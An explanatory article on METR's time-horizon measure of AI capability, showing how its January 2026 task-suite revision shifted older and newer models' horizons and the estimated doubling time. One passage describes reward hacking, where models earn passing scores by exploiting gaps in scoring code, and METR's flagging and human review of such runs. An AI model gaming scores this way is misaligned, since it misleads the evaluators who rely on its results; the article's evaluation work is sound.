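# Why revising a benchmark can change the apparent trend in AI capabilities

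## How do tasks become a capability trend?

Researchers usually track progress in AI by giving successive models the same benchmark, a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and plotting each model's score against its release date. A line through those points is a capability trend. Forecasters extend these lines, and AI developers and governments use them to plan. But the line depends on the tasks and the statistical method as well as the models. If a benchmark's maintainers add, fix or remove tasks and then recompute the scores, an older model's score can fall and a newer model's score can rise even though neither model has changed.

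The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its chart tracks how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI models fail at it more often than they succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method and applied it to models released between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR kept the method but revised the set of tasks and made new estimates for 14 models (METR, 2026).

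### Tasks and human times

A task suite is the fixed set of tasks that every model attempts. The 2025 suite had 170 of them, from three sources:

- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person anywhere from one minute to 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, each meant to fill eight hours.
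- SWAA, short for "software atomic actions", supplied 66 single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password.

METR wrote the SWAA tasks because the older models could not pass any of the other tasks. GPT-3 solved no HCAST tasks. GPT-2 could not run in METR's test software, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it zeros on everything except SWAA.

METR measures a task's difficulty by its human time. It pays skilled professionals to do the task under the same conditions as the models, then takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because completion times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and because it predicted the models' results better.

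Kwa and colleagues left failed attempts out when calculating how long each task takes people. Many people had failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, and the pay scheme encouraged them to give up early and move on. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving these attempts out probably makes the recorded times too short for long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Some tasks have no usable timings. Researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks in the 2025 suite, and the revised suite uses an expert's estimate for 29% of its 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

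A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A "two-hour task" therefore means one that takes a competent newcomer two hours.

The models then attempt the tasks inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model its prompts and tools and runs it in a loop. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task; METR now launches six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the level of human performance. A model's success rate on a task is the share of its runs that pass.

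### The curve and its two numbers

Success rates fall as human time grows, and fairly regularly: in the 2025 data the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success. METR summarises this decline, for each model, with a curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is a task's human time and p is the predicted chance that the model completes it. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and equals one half when x is zero. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

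When a task's human time t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model's fitted success rate, p, is 50%. This makes h the model's 50% time horizon, or horizon for short. The slope, β, sets how quickly the fitted success rate changes around h.

Suppose a hypothetical model, similar to real ones, has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. The curve gives it a 77% chance of success on quarter-hour tasks, 65% on half-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks, 23% on four-hour tasks and 14% on eight-hour tasks. Its chance of success reaches 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of the horizon. This agrees with the finding of Kwa and colleagues that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A larger slope β would make the same decline happen over a narrower range of task lengths without changing the horizon h.

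Tasks come in families, such as crosswords of different sizes, and a model that solves one task in a family tends to solve the others. METR therefore weights each task in the fit by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of four gets a weight of one half, so the family counts as two tasks instead of four.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They can also complete some tasks longer than their horizon. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of 110 minutes and still completed several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the figures, at one point incorrectly describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. The 50% success rate is an average over quite different tasks.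 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR fits each model's curve separately and bases task difficulty on human times. The usual item response model is a statistical model that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items from the same results, so one taker's answers can shift another's score. In METR's version, GPT-5's results cannot change GPT-4's horizon. If GPT-4's horizon changes, the cause must be a change in the tasks, their human times, GPT-4's own runs or the fitting procedure.

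### From horizons to a doubling time

As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons. It uses them only to plot the horizons, so the exponential growth in the chart comes from the data rather than from an assumption built into the curve.

The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. For example, the step from one minute to two minutes is as tall as the step from one hour to two hours. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the fitted frontier horizon takes to double.

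We can roughly estimate the doubling time from the two ends of the 2025 chart. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds and o3 had one of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long, or just under twelve doublings. The two models came out a little over six years apart, so each doubling took about 190 days. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line through all the frontier models and got 207 days, close to seven months. o3 lies above that line, which is part of why the two-point estimate gives a shorter doubling time.

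A doubling time of d days corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 2^(365/d). With a doubling time of 207 days, horizons grow about 3.4-fold in a year. Yearly factors are useful because differences in growth look smaller when expressed as doubling times. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, raising it from about 3.4 to about 11.5.

The logarithmic axis also separates the level of the line from its slope. If every horizon were half as long as METR estimates, the whole line would drop by one doubling and keep its slope. Kwa and colleagues calculated how such errors would affect a forecast. They started from o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and used a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about eight doublings away, which takes 4.8 years. Halving all horizons would delay that date by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling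 time would delay it by another 4.8 years. Extrapolation is therefore fairly robust to errors that change the horizons of old and new models by the same factor, but errors that affect them unequally change the slope.

### What the confidence interval covers

The suite is only a sample, and other tasks of the same general sort would have given somewhat different horizons. METR estimates how different with a procedure called the bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and recomputes everything from the redrawn data. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For the doubling time, the interval was 166 to 240 days, which corresponds to 4.6-fold to 2.9-fold growth a year.

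Time horizons for individual models are much less certain. In a METR note written nine months later, one of the paper's main authors cites an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He adds that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. For earlier models, the interval typically extended about a factor of two in each direction.

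The trend's slope can be more reliable than the individual horizon estimates because their errors are correlated across models. If a redrawn suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together, and the trend line moves up with little change in slope. For the same reason, a comparison between two models on one suite is somewhat more reliable than either horizon alone, though the same author sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

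The bootstrap only resamples tasks already in the suite, so it cannot show how including a missing kind of task would have changed the results. It also treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, varied those times as well. The intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. This is reassuring about the slope, but the reanalysis lacked the data to check whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and an error that grows with task length would change the slope. The METR author reports a colleague's related worry that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so systematically misjudging their length could distort the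 apparent acceleration of 2025.

### Why not just report a percentage?

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which is simpler than a time horizon and needs no human timings, but depends heavily on the mix of tasks. On the short tasks in SWAA, Claude 3 Opus succeeded 98% of the time and o1 100%. On HCAST, they scored 25% and 54%. A benchmark combining the two could therefore show anything from a near-tie to a twofold lead for o1, depending on the share of short tasks. The models' time horizons were about 6 minutes and 39 minutes, and these should stay about the same if the mix changes, as long as the curve describes the models well at every length.

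Adding hard tasks to a benchmark can lower models' scores and narrow the gaps between them, even if their results on the original tasks stay the same. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and its maintainers add n more that no model solves. Every model's percentage score is then multiplied by N/(N + n). With 170 old tasks and 30 new ones, this factor is 0.85, so a model at 60% drops to 51% and a model at 40% drops to 34%. The gap between them narrows from 20 percentage points to 17.

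In a logistic fit, each task affects the horizon h in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the predicted probability, so a failure that the curve already predicted as nearly certain has almost no effect. Suppose the 30 new tasks each take a person 16 hours, and a model has a horizon of two minutes and the same slope of 0.6 as before. Its curve predicts about a 0.5% chance of success on each task, so failing all 30 hardly changes its horizon.

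For a model with an eight-hour horizon, by contrast, the curve predicts a 35% success rate on 16-hour tasks, which means ten or eleven successes on the thirty new ones. If the model fails them all, the old curve no longer fits the results, and refitting it lowers the estimated horizon.

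## What changed when METR revised its suite in January 2026?

By late 2025, METR was running short of tasks that the newest models could not do. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates take people eight hours or less, and frontier models could already complete many of them, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR had started building longer tasks and improving its existing ones. On 29 January 2026 it released a revised suite, switched to different software for running the tests, and published new time horizons for 14 models. METR calls the original suite Time Horizon 1 (TH1) and the revised one Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1).

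### Changes to the tasks and models

The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated another 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 have a new definition, 13 have a new human time and 13 have both. The remaining 102 tasks from the old suite are unchanged and make up 45% of the new one.

All 73 added tasks come from HCAST and have passed METR's quality checks since the 2025 suite was released. The revised suite has 157 HCAST tasks, 66 SWAA tasks and five RE-Bench problems, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a technical post from March. The old suite had 97, 66 and seven, so the 15 removals must have been 13 HCAST tasks and two RE-Bench problems. SWAA's very short tasks now make up 29% of the suite, down from 39%.

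METR says it generally removed or updated tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring code contained errors, or they were easy to reward-hack. Reward hacking means getting a passing score without doing the work the task is meant to test, for instance by exploiting a gap in the scoring code. Besides fixing or removing tasks that are easy to reward-hack, METR checks for reward hacking after every evaluation. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs. According to METR's results page, several human reviewers then check those runs and decide on any changes to the scores.

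The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. These tasks matter most for the newest models, but METR has human timings for only five of them, down from six in the old suite. The other 26 have only rough estimates. Where METR could compare estimates with actual timings, its analysis suggested that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length, so a task labelled as 16 hours could easily take five or six. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the expanded suite as already nearly saturated, even with the added long tasks.

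METR had TH1 estimates for 33 models and re-estimated 14 of them. Some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some models were so far behind the frontier at release that a new estimate was unlikely to affect the trend.

### Old and new horizons

METR published old and new horizons side by side for seven of the models. The table gives them in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It includes two versions of GPT-4, the original from March 2023 (0314) and an update from November 2023 (1106).

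| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | March 2023 | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 [44–144] | 101 [58–170] | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] | +55% |
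| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] | +11% |

These figures are from January. In March, METR found that correcting an error in its fitting procedure lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The old figure for o3 also differs from the 110 minutes in the paper by Kwa and colleagues.

The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell, while those for all five models from 2025 rose. This can happen because a new task raises a model's fitted curve if the model does better on it than the curve predicted, and lowers the curve if the model does worse.

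The revision also reduced the apparent progress between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4. The November version's horizon was 57% longer on the old suite, but the difference is 3% on the new one.

METR says the larger suite gives tighter estimates, especially at the upper end. This is clearly true for Opus 4.5, where the upper limit of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But most of the gain in precision was for that one model. GPT-5's upper limit is still about four times its lower limit, as it was under TH1, and the intervals for the two GPT-4 versions became slightly wider in proportion. Adding long tasks could not have narrowed the GPT-4 intervals much, since such tasks provide little information about a model with a horizon of four minutes.

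### The new doubling times

METR also recalculated the trend, using three different starting points.

| Models released | TH1 doubling time | TH1.1 doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days [162–223] | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days [129–211] | 130.8 days [107–161] |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed. METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old horizons with the later models' new ones in what it calls a "stitched" trend. The TH1 doubling time is a little shorter than the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues reported, but it also covers models released after their paper.

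For models since 2023, the doubling time of time horizons fell by 21%. The growth rate is the inverse of the doubling time, so it rose by 26%, from 2.21 to 2.79 doublings a year. METR describes progress as 20% more rapid, which is closer to the fall in the doubling time than to the rise in the growth rate. The old trend implies 4.6-fold growth a year, and the new one implies 6.9-fold growth.

The old and new trends since 2023 are fitted to slightly different sets of models, as METR points out, and this alone could change the slope. For just the seven models in the first table, a straight line through the old horizons on a logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of 174 days, and a line through the new horizons gives 138 days. The growth rate again rises by 26%, so the different sets of models probably don't explain the steeper trend.

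Some readers took the release as evidence that AI progress had sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, treats the faster estimates as the most relevant news in the update. It estimates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post accepts that the faster growth could be an artifact of METR's choice of tasks, because they cover only coding and AI companies focus on coding more than other skills.

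The revision raised estimated growth since 2024 from about 10-fold to 17-fold a year, though METR gives no confidence interval for either figure. The difference between the threefold and tenfold estimates comes from the period covered, not the revision. The headline doubling time of seven months, which is about threefold growth a year, is an average since 2019. On the old suite, the doubling time for models since 2024 was already 109 days, which is tenfold growth a year.

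### Comparing one generation with the next

People often want to know how much better a new model is than an earlier one. Two horizons and two release dates are enough to calculate an implied doubling time:

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(newer horizon / older horizon)

OpenAI's GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4 0314. On the old suite, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 0314 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, a 25.6-fold increase. That is 4.68 doublings, or one about every 188 days. On the new suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase. That is 5.93 doublings, or one about every 148 days.

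GPT-5 came out 109 days before Claude Opus 4.5, and the revision had the opposite effect on this pair, making progress look slower. On the old suite, the time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 289, a 2.1-fold increase that implies a doubling time of 102 days. On the revised suite, it rose from 214 minutes to 320, a 1.5-fold increase that implies a doubling time of 188 days.

The same revision made the long trend steeper and the latest step flatter. As of December 2025, the doubling time had dropped from 188 days to 102 on the old figures, which looks like a sharp acceleration, but had risen from 148 days to 188 on the new figures, which looks like a slowdown.

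Much of this is due to GPT-5, whose horizon rose by 55%, more than that of any other model in the table. The long comparison ends with GPT-5, and the short one starts with it. As with the slope of the whole trend, a comparison changes only if its two models' horizons change by different percentages. GPT-4 0314's horizon fell by 35% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which added 1.26 doublings to the long comparison. Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only 11%, which removed about half a doubling from the short one.

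Two further pairs show how much the answer depends on the choice of models.

| From | To | Days | Increase, TH1 | Increase, TH1.1 | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | GPT-5 | 877 | 25.6-fold | 61-fold | 188 days | 148 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Opus 4.5 | 273 | 5.2-fold | 5.3-fold | 115 days | 113 days |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 113 | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 204 days | 137 days |
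| GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | 109 | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 102 days | 188 days |

The revision made almost no difference to the total growth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, a span that covers most of 2025. It mainly changed how that growth was divided among releases. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was much larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5 on the old suite but smaller on the new one, so the revision changed which release looked like the big leap of 2025.

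The short comparisons are very sensitive to small errors, though. If GPT-5's new horizon were 10% lower or higher, the doubling time from GPT-4 0314 to GPT-5 would still be between 144 and 152 days, but the doubling time from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 could be anywhere from 149 to 246 days. GPT-5's confidence interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes, so a 10% error is quite plausible, and the apparent slowdown is no better established than the apparent acceleration was.

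### How much of the change came from the new software?

When METR revised its tasks, it also switched its test software from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The change matters because a model can do better with one scaffold or set of prompts than with another.

To separate the two changes, METR ran three models on both suites with both kinds of software. The horizons are in minutes.

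| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |

The last column is slightly different from METR's main TH1.1 estimates, which are 121 minutes for o3 and 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changes in any of the comparisons. For o3, the horizon rises 27%, from 94 to 119 minutes, but the share due to the new software or the new tasks depends on which is changed first. Changing the software first lowers the horizon by 17%, to 78 minutes, and the new tasks then raise it by 53%, to 119. Changing the tasks first raises the horizon by 23%, to 116 minutes, and the new software then adds 3%. The same four numbers support both breakdowns, so they don't settle whether the new software helped or hurt o3.

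The result is similar for GPT-4o. Either change alone lowers its horizon from 9.2 minutes to about 6, and both together lower it to 5, so whichever is made first appears to cause about three-quarters of the fall.

The order matters because the effect of the software depends on the tasks. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect made a clear difference to o3 and GPT-4o on the old tasks but very little on the new ones, at least for o3. Averaging the two orders for o3 gives a 37% increase from the tasks and an 8% decrease from the software, but this is only one convention for splitting the total, and the table doesn't show that it is the right one.

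METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes and that most of them come from the new tasks and from random noise between runs. The runs on the new suite support this. The runs on the old tasks, where METR compared five models, support it less clearly. Opus 4.5's estimate fell 7%, from 289 minutes to 270. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has no TH1.1 estimate in METR's main comparison, rose 34%, from 122 minutes to 164, even though the tasks were the same. That increase is larger than the whole effect of the revision on o3, Opus 4, Opus 4.5 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

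Much of this difference may be due to chance. METR compared each model's scores on the two systems task by task, using a paired t-test. Only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference, and both scored higher with Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Sonnet 4.5's horizon moved by a third even though its scores did not differ significantly.

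On a logistic curve with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a 34% longer horizon corresponds to a success rate about six percentage points higher on tasks near the horizon, and a smaller difference on much shorter or longer tasks. A few extra successes on tasks of two or three hours are therefore enough to lengthen the horizon by that much.

METR also compared scores on the two systems task by task. Scores were higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant for only three. METR examined the outliers and found nothing systematic. It thinks the imbalance comes mostly from GPT-4o and o3.

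The comparison leaves out GPT-5, so it cannot show how much of that model's 55% rise came from the new tasks. That rise had a large effect on the comparisons between generations. Sonnet 4.5 gained 34% on unchanged tasks, so part of GPT-5's increase could easily have come from the software or from chance.

METR ran GPT-4 0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks before the models were withdrawn, but only with Vivaria, the old software. The move to Inspect therefore cannot explain why GPT-4 0314's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 in TH1.1. The comparison between GPT-4 0314 and GPT-5 also mixes the two kinds of software, though the effect is probably small. If GPT-4 0314 lost a sixth of its horizon in the move, as GPT-4o did on the new tasks, its horizon would be 2.9 minutes, and the implied doubling time up to GPT-5 would be about 142 days instead of 148.

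### Are the changes within the margin of error?

METR reports that the new horizons generally fall within the old confidence intervals. Of the seven models in the first table, only GPT-4 1106 falls outside its old interval, with a new horizon of 3.6 minutes against a lower limit of 4.0. The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is also just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. These results might suggest that chance could explain all the changes.

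But comparing the new estimate with the old interval is a weak test, as METR acknowledges for the doubling time. The old interval shows how far an estimate might move if METR replaced the entire suite with a fresh sample of similar tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the new suite, 155 were already in the old one, including the 53 that METR updated. If the old suite happened to contain unusually easy tasks, most of them are still there, and they affect both estimates in the same direction. The two estimates should therefore differ less than estimates from two separate samples would, so a shift that stays within the old interval can still be surprisingly large.

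A simplified calculation gives a sense of the difference. Suppose an estimate behaves like an average over tasks, each with the same variance s². If two suites have n₁ and n₂ tasks and share m of them, the variance of the difference between their averages is:

s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ − 2m/(n₁n₂))

The old suite had 170 tasks and the new one has 228, with 155 in common. With that overlap, the typical difference between the two estimates is only 62% as large as the old estimate's standard error, compared with 132% if the suites shared no tasks. Shrinking the old interval for the doubling time to 62% of its width gives a range of about 142 to 192 days, which excludes the new figure of 131 days. If the 53 updated tasks count as completely new, the range is about 132 to 207 days, and the new figure is right at the edge.

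This is only a rough guide, because it ignores task families and treats every task as equally informative, although the long tasks, many of them new, matter far more for a model like Opus 4.5. Still, it suggests the change in the trend is about as large as chance would plausibly produce, or larger.

The new doubling time is inside the old interval, but the old doubling time of 165 days is outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days, so the result depends on which interval is used. A better test would repeatedly resample the shared tasks for both suites together, recompute both trends each time, and look at the spread of the differences between them. METR has published the data for both versions, so other researchers could run this test.

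METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different underlying trend. It therefore does not attribute the change in the trend to noise alone. It describes the difference as a natural result of updating the pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria. It adds that the process showed how important it is to define which tasks the suite is meant to represent.

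METR considers the new suite better overall, even though it measures a slightly different quantity. The repairs and the narrower interval for Opus 4.5 support that view, but the lack of human timings for the longest tasks counts against it. Mixing estimates from the two versions is risky, and it is easy to do by mistake because many models have only a TH1 estimate. For example, comparing GPT-5's horizon from the old suite with Opus 4.5's from the new one would show a 2.3-fold increase, which is more than either suite shows by itself.

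## How can the same revision lower older models and raise newer ones?

A model's horizon depends mostly on the tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In a logistic fit, the information a task gives about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's fitted success rate on that task. This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90% and about 0.01 when p is 99%.

On the new suite, GPT-4 0314 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a 214-minute task gives about a ninth as much information about GPT-4 as a 3.5-minute task does, and the reverse is true for GPT-5. Largely different tasks therefore determine the two models' horizons, even though both models attempt the same suite.

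A revision can therefore affect the two models in opposite ways. A task is hard for its length if models pass it less often than other tasks that take people the same time, and easy for its length if they pass it more often. Adding short tasks that are hard for their length lowers the older model's horizon, while adding long tasks that are easy for their length raises the newer model's.

### A worked example

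Suppose a suite groups its tasks into equal-sized bins by how long they take humans. A model's horizon is the time at which a straight line between its success rates in two neighbouring bins crosses 50%, with time on a logarithmic scale.

On the original tasks, an older model passes 70% of the 2-minute tasks and 50% of the 8-minute ones, so its horizon is 8 minutes. A newer model passes 50% of the 128-minute tasks and 10% of the 512-minute ones, so its horizon is 128 minutes. That is 16 times as long, or four doublings. If the models came out two years apart, the doubling time is six months.

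The maintainers now double the number of tasks in each bin. The added short tasks are hard for their length, and the added long tasks are easy for theirs.

| Model | Task length | Original tasks | Added tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 2 minutes | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Older | 8 minutes | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Newer | 128 minutes | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Newer | 512 minutes | 10% | 50% | 30% |

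The older model's success rate now falls from 60% to 30% between 2 and 8 minutes, a span of two doublings. It reaches 50% a third of the way along, which is two-thirds of a doubling above 2 minutes, so the model's horizon is 2 × 2^(2/3), or 3.2 minutes. The newer model's success rate also falls from 60% to 30%, but between 128 and 512 minutes, so its horizon is 128 × 2^(2/3), or 203 minutes.

The newer model's horizon is now 64 times the older one's, or six doublings instead of four. Over two years, that means the horizon doubles every four months instead of every six, and grows eightfold a year instead of fourfold. Neither model's performance on the original tasks has changed.

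Fitting logistic curves to the same pooled success rates, instead of interpolating with straight lines, gives horizons of 3.1 and 200 minutes, which are still six doublings apart.

### Revisions that leave the trend alone

Now suppose that, on the original tasks, both models pass 70% of tasks a quarter as long as their own horizon, 50% of tasks at their horizon and 10% of tasks four times as long as their horizon. The short tasks added above are then as hard as original tasks four times their length, and the added long tasks are as easy as original tasks a quarter of their length. Other combinations of length and difficulty give different trends.

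| Added short tasks | Added long tasks | Older model | Newer model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8 min | 128 min | 6 months |
| Same difficulty | Same difficulty | 8 min | 128 min | 6 months |
| Harder | Easier | 3.2 min | 203 min | 4 months |
| Harder | Harder | 3.2 min | 51 min | 6 months |
| Easier | Easier | 12.7 min | 203 min | 6 months |
| Easier | Harder | 12.7 min | 51 min | 12 months |

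If the added tasks are as difficult for their length as the original ones, the estimated horizons stay the same but become more precise. Doubling the number of independent tasks reduces the standard error by about 30%.

If the added tasks are harder than the original ones at every length, both models lose one and a third doublings. Each horizon falls by 60%, but the doubling time is still six months. The trend changes only when the difference in difficulty between added and original tasks varies with task length. If the added short tasks are easier than the originals and the added long ones are harder, the models end up only two doublings apart, and the doubling time appears twice as long.

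A revision steepens the trend when it makes tasks near the newer models' horizons easier for their length, relative to tasks near the older models' horizons.

The new doubling time follows from how far each horizon moves:

new doubling time = T / (G + a − b)

Here T is the time between the two releases, G is the number of doublings between the models on the old suite, and a and b are the changes in the newer and older models' horizons, respectively, also in doublings. In the first example, the doubling time on the new suite is 24 / (4 + 2/3 + 4/3), or four months.

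A few tasks can greatly change one model's horizon while barely affecting the others. METR recalculated its horizons without the new suite's 34 public tasks. Most changed by no more than 5–10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems. On four of these problems, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%.

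Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems good at optimisation problems in general. METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. The case also shows that a task can be easy for its length for one model but hard for the model immediately before it. A maintainer who checks new tasks against existing models may therefore miss how those tasks will affect the results of later ones.

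### Why is human time an imperfect label?

METR calls the time a task takes humans a "very imperfect proxy" for its difficulty. A task can be harder or easier for a model than its length suggests, so adding tasks can change the estimate of a model's ability as well as make it more precise.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the TH1.1 data, estimated how imperfectly human time predicts a task's difficulty for models. It used an item response model in which difficulty depends on human time plus a random amount specific to each task. This gives each task an equivalent time, which is the length of a typical task that is just as hard for models. For a sizeable share of tasks, the equivalent time was 22 times the actual human time.

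Some of that spread may be error in the human-time labels. A statistician who works with METR replied that the reanalysis treats estimated and measured human times alike, so noise in the estimates looks like variation in difficulty. Even so, the reanalysis found a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own. Scatter in difficulty doesn't bias the trend much if the scatter is similar at every task length.

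One reason for the scatter is that METR tries to leave expertise out of the measurement. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with a METR researcher, the host Daniel Filan compares multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Both may take about the same few minutes for people who can do them, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Timing only the people who succeed leaves that difference out of the measurement.

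Rein replies that this is partly the point. Models can answer olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can, yet they fail at errands, and METR wants to measure something closer to the number of steps a task requires. But the suite still contains tasks that depend more on knowledge. Rein's example is an attack on a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm, which requires knowing which published attacks exist and how to adapt them. A model trained on that literature might find the task easier than its length suggests, but could fail a task that takes people just as long and has many dependent steps.

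The topics of the added tasks can also affect the trend. In its note on the limits of the metric, METR reports that applying its method to other fields gave similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Poor perception is part of the reason. The 2026 revision stayed within HCAST, so it didn't introduce a gap of that size, but HCAST covers several fields. If the added short tasks came mostly from one field and the added long tasks from another, the models' relative strengths in those fields would affect the trend.

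Tasks also differ in how messy they are. An earlier version of Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that models do much worse on less structured tasks. On AXRP, Filan and Rein discuss the finding that messiness helps predict success even after accounting for human time. Rein would like to use messiness, but sees the subjectivity of the ratings as a problem. One of his colleagues would say none of METR's tasks are messy, because a program can score them all and the instructions explain what to do.

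The labels also depend on whom METR times. These people lack the context of those who do the work every day, and their experience varies by field. According to METR, the contractors who attempt software tasks have more experience than those who attempt machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. A one-hour label may therefore represent more work in software than in the other two fields, so changing the mix of fields could change the average difficulty of a one-hour task.

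In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues more broadly that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a horizon as a fact about human workers in general. It is less serious for the trend, because the slope would change only if the bias differed between short and long tasks.

### Labels that go wrong at one end

There is some reason to think it does differ. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a post by someone who wrote one of the tasks, points out that METR mostly stopped its timed attempts at around eight hours and counted only the successful ones. If one task takes anywhere from one to ten hours and another takes anywhere from one to a hundred, the successes under eight hours would look about the same, so both tasks would get about the same label.

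Estimated times may be wrong in the other direction. Nobody completed the contributor's task in METR's timed attempts, so METR's main evidence was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the reported time was longer. The contributor trusts the tester but is wary of the incentive, and notes that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard version.

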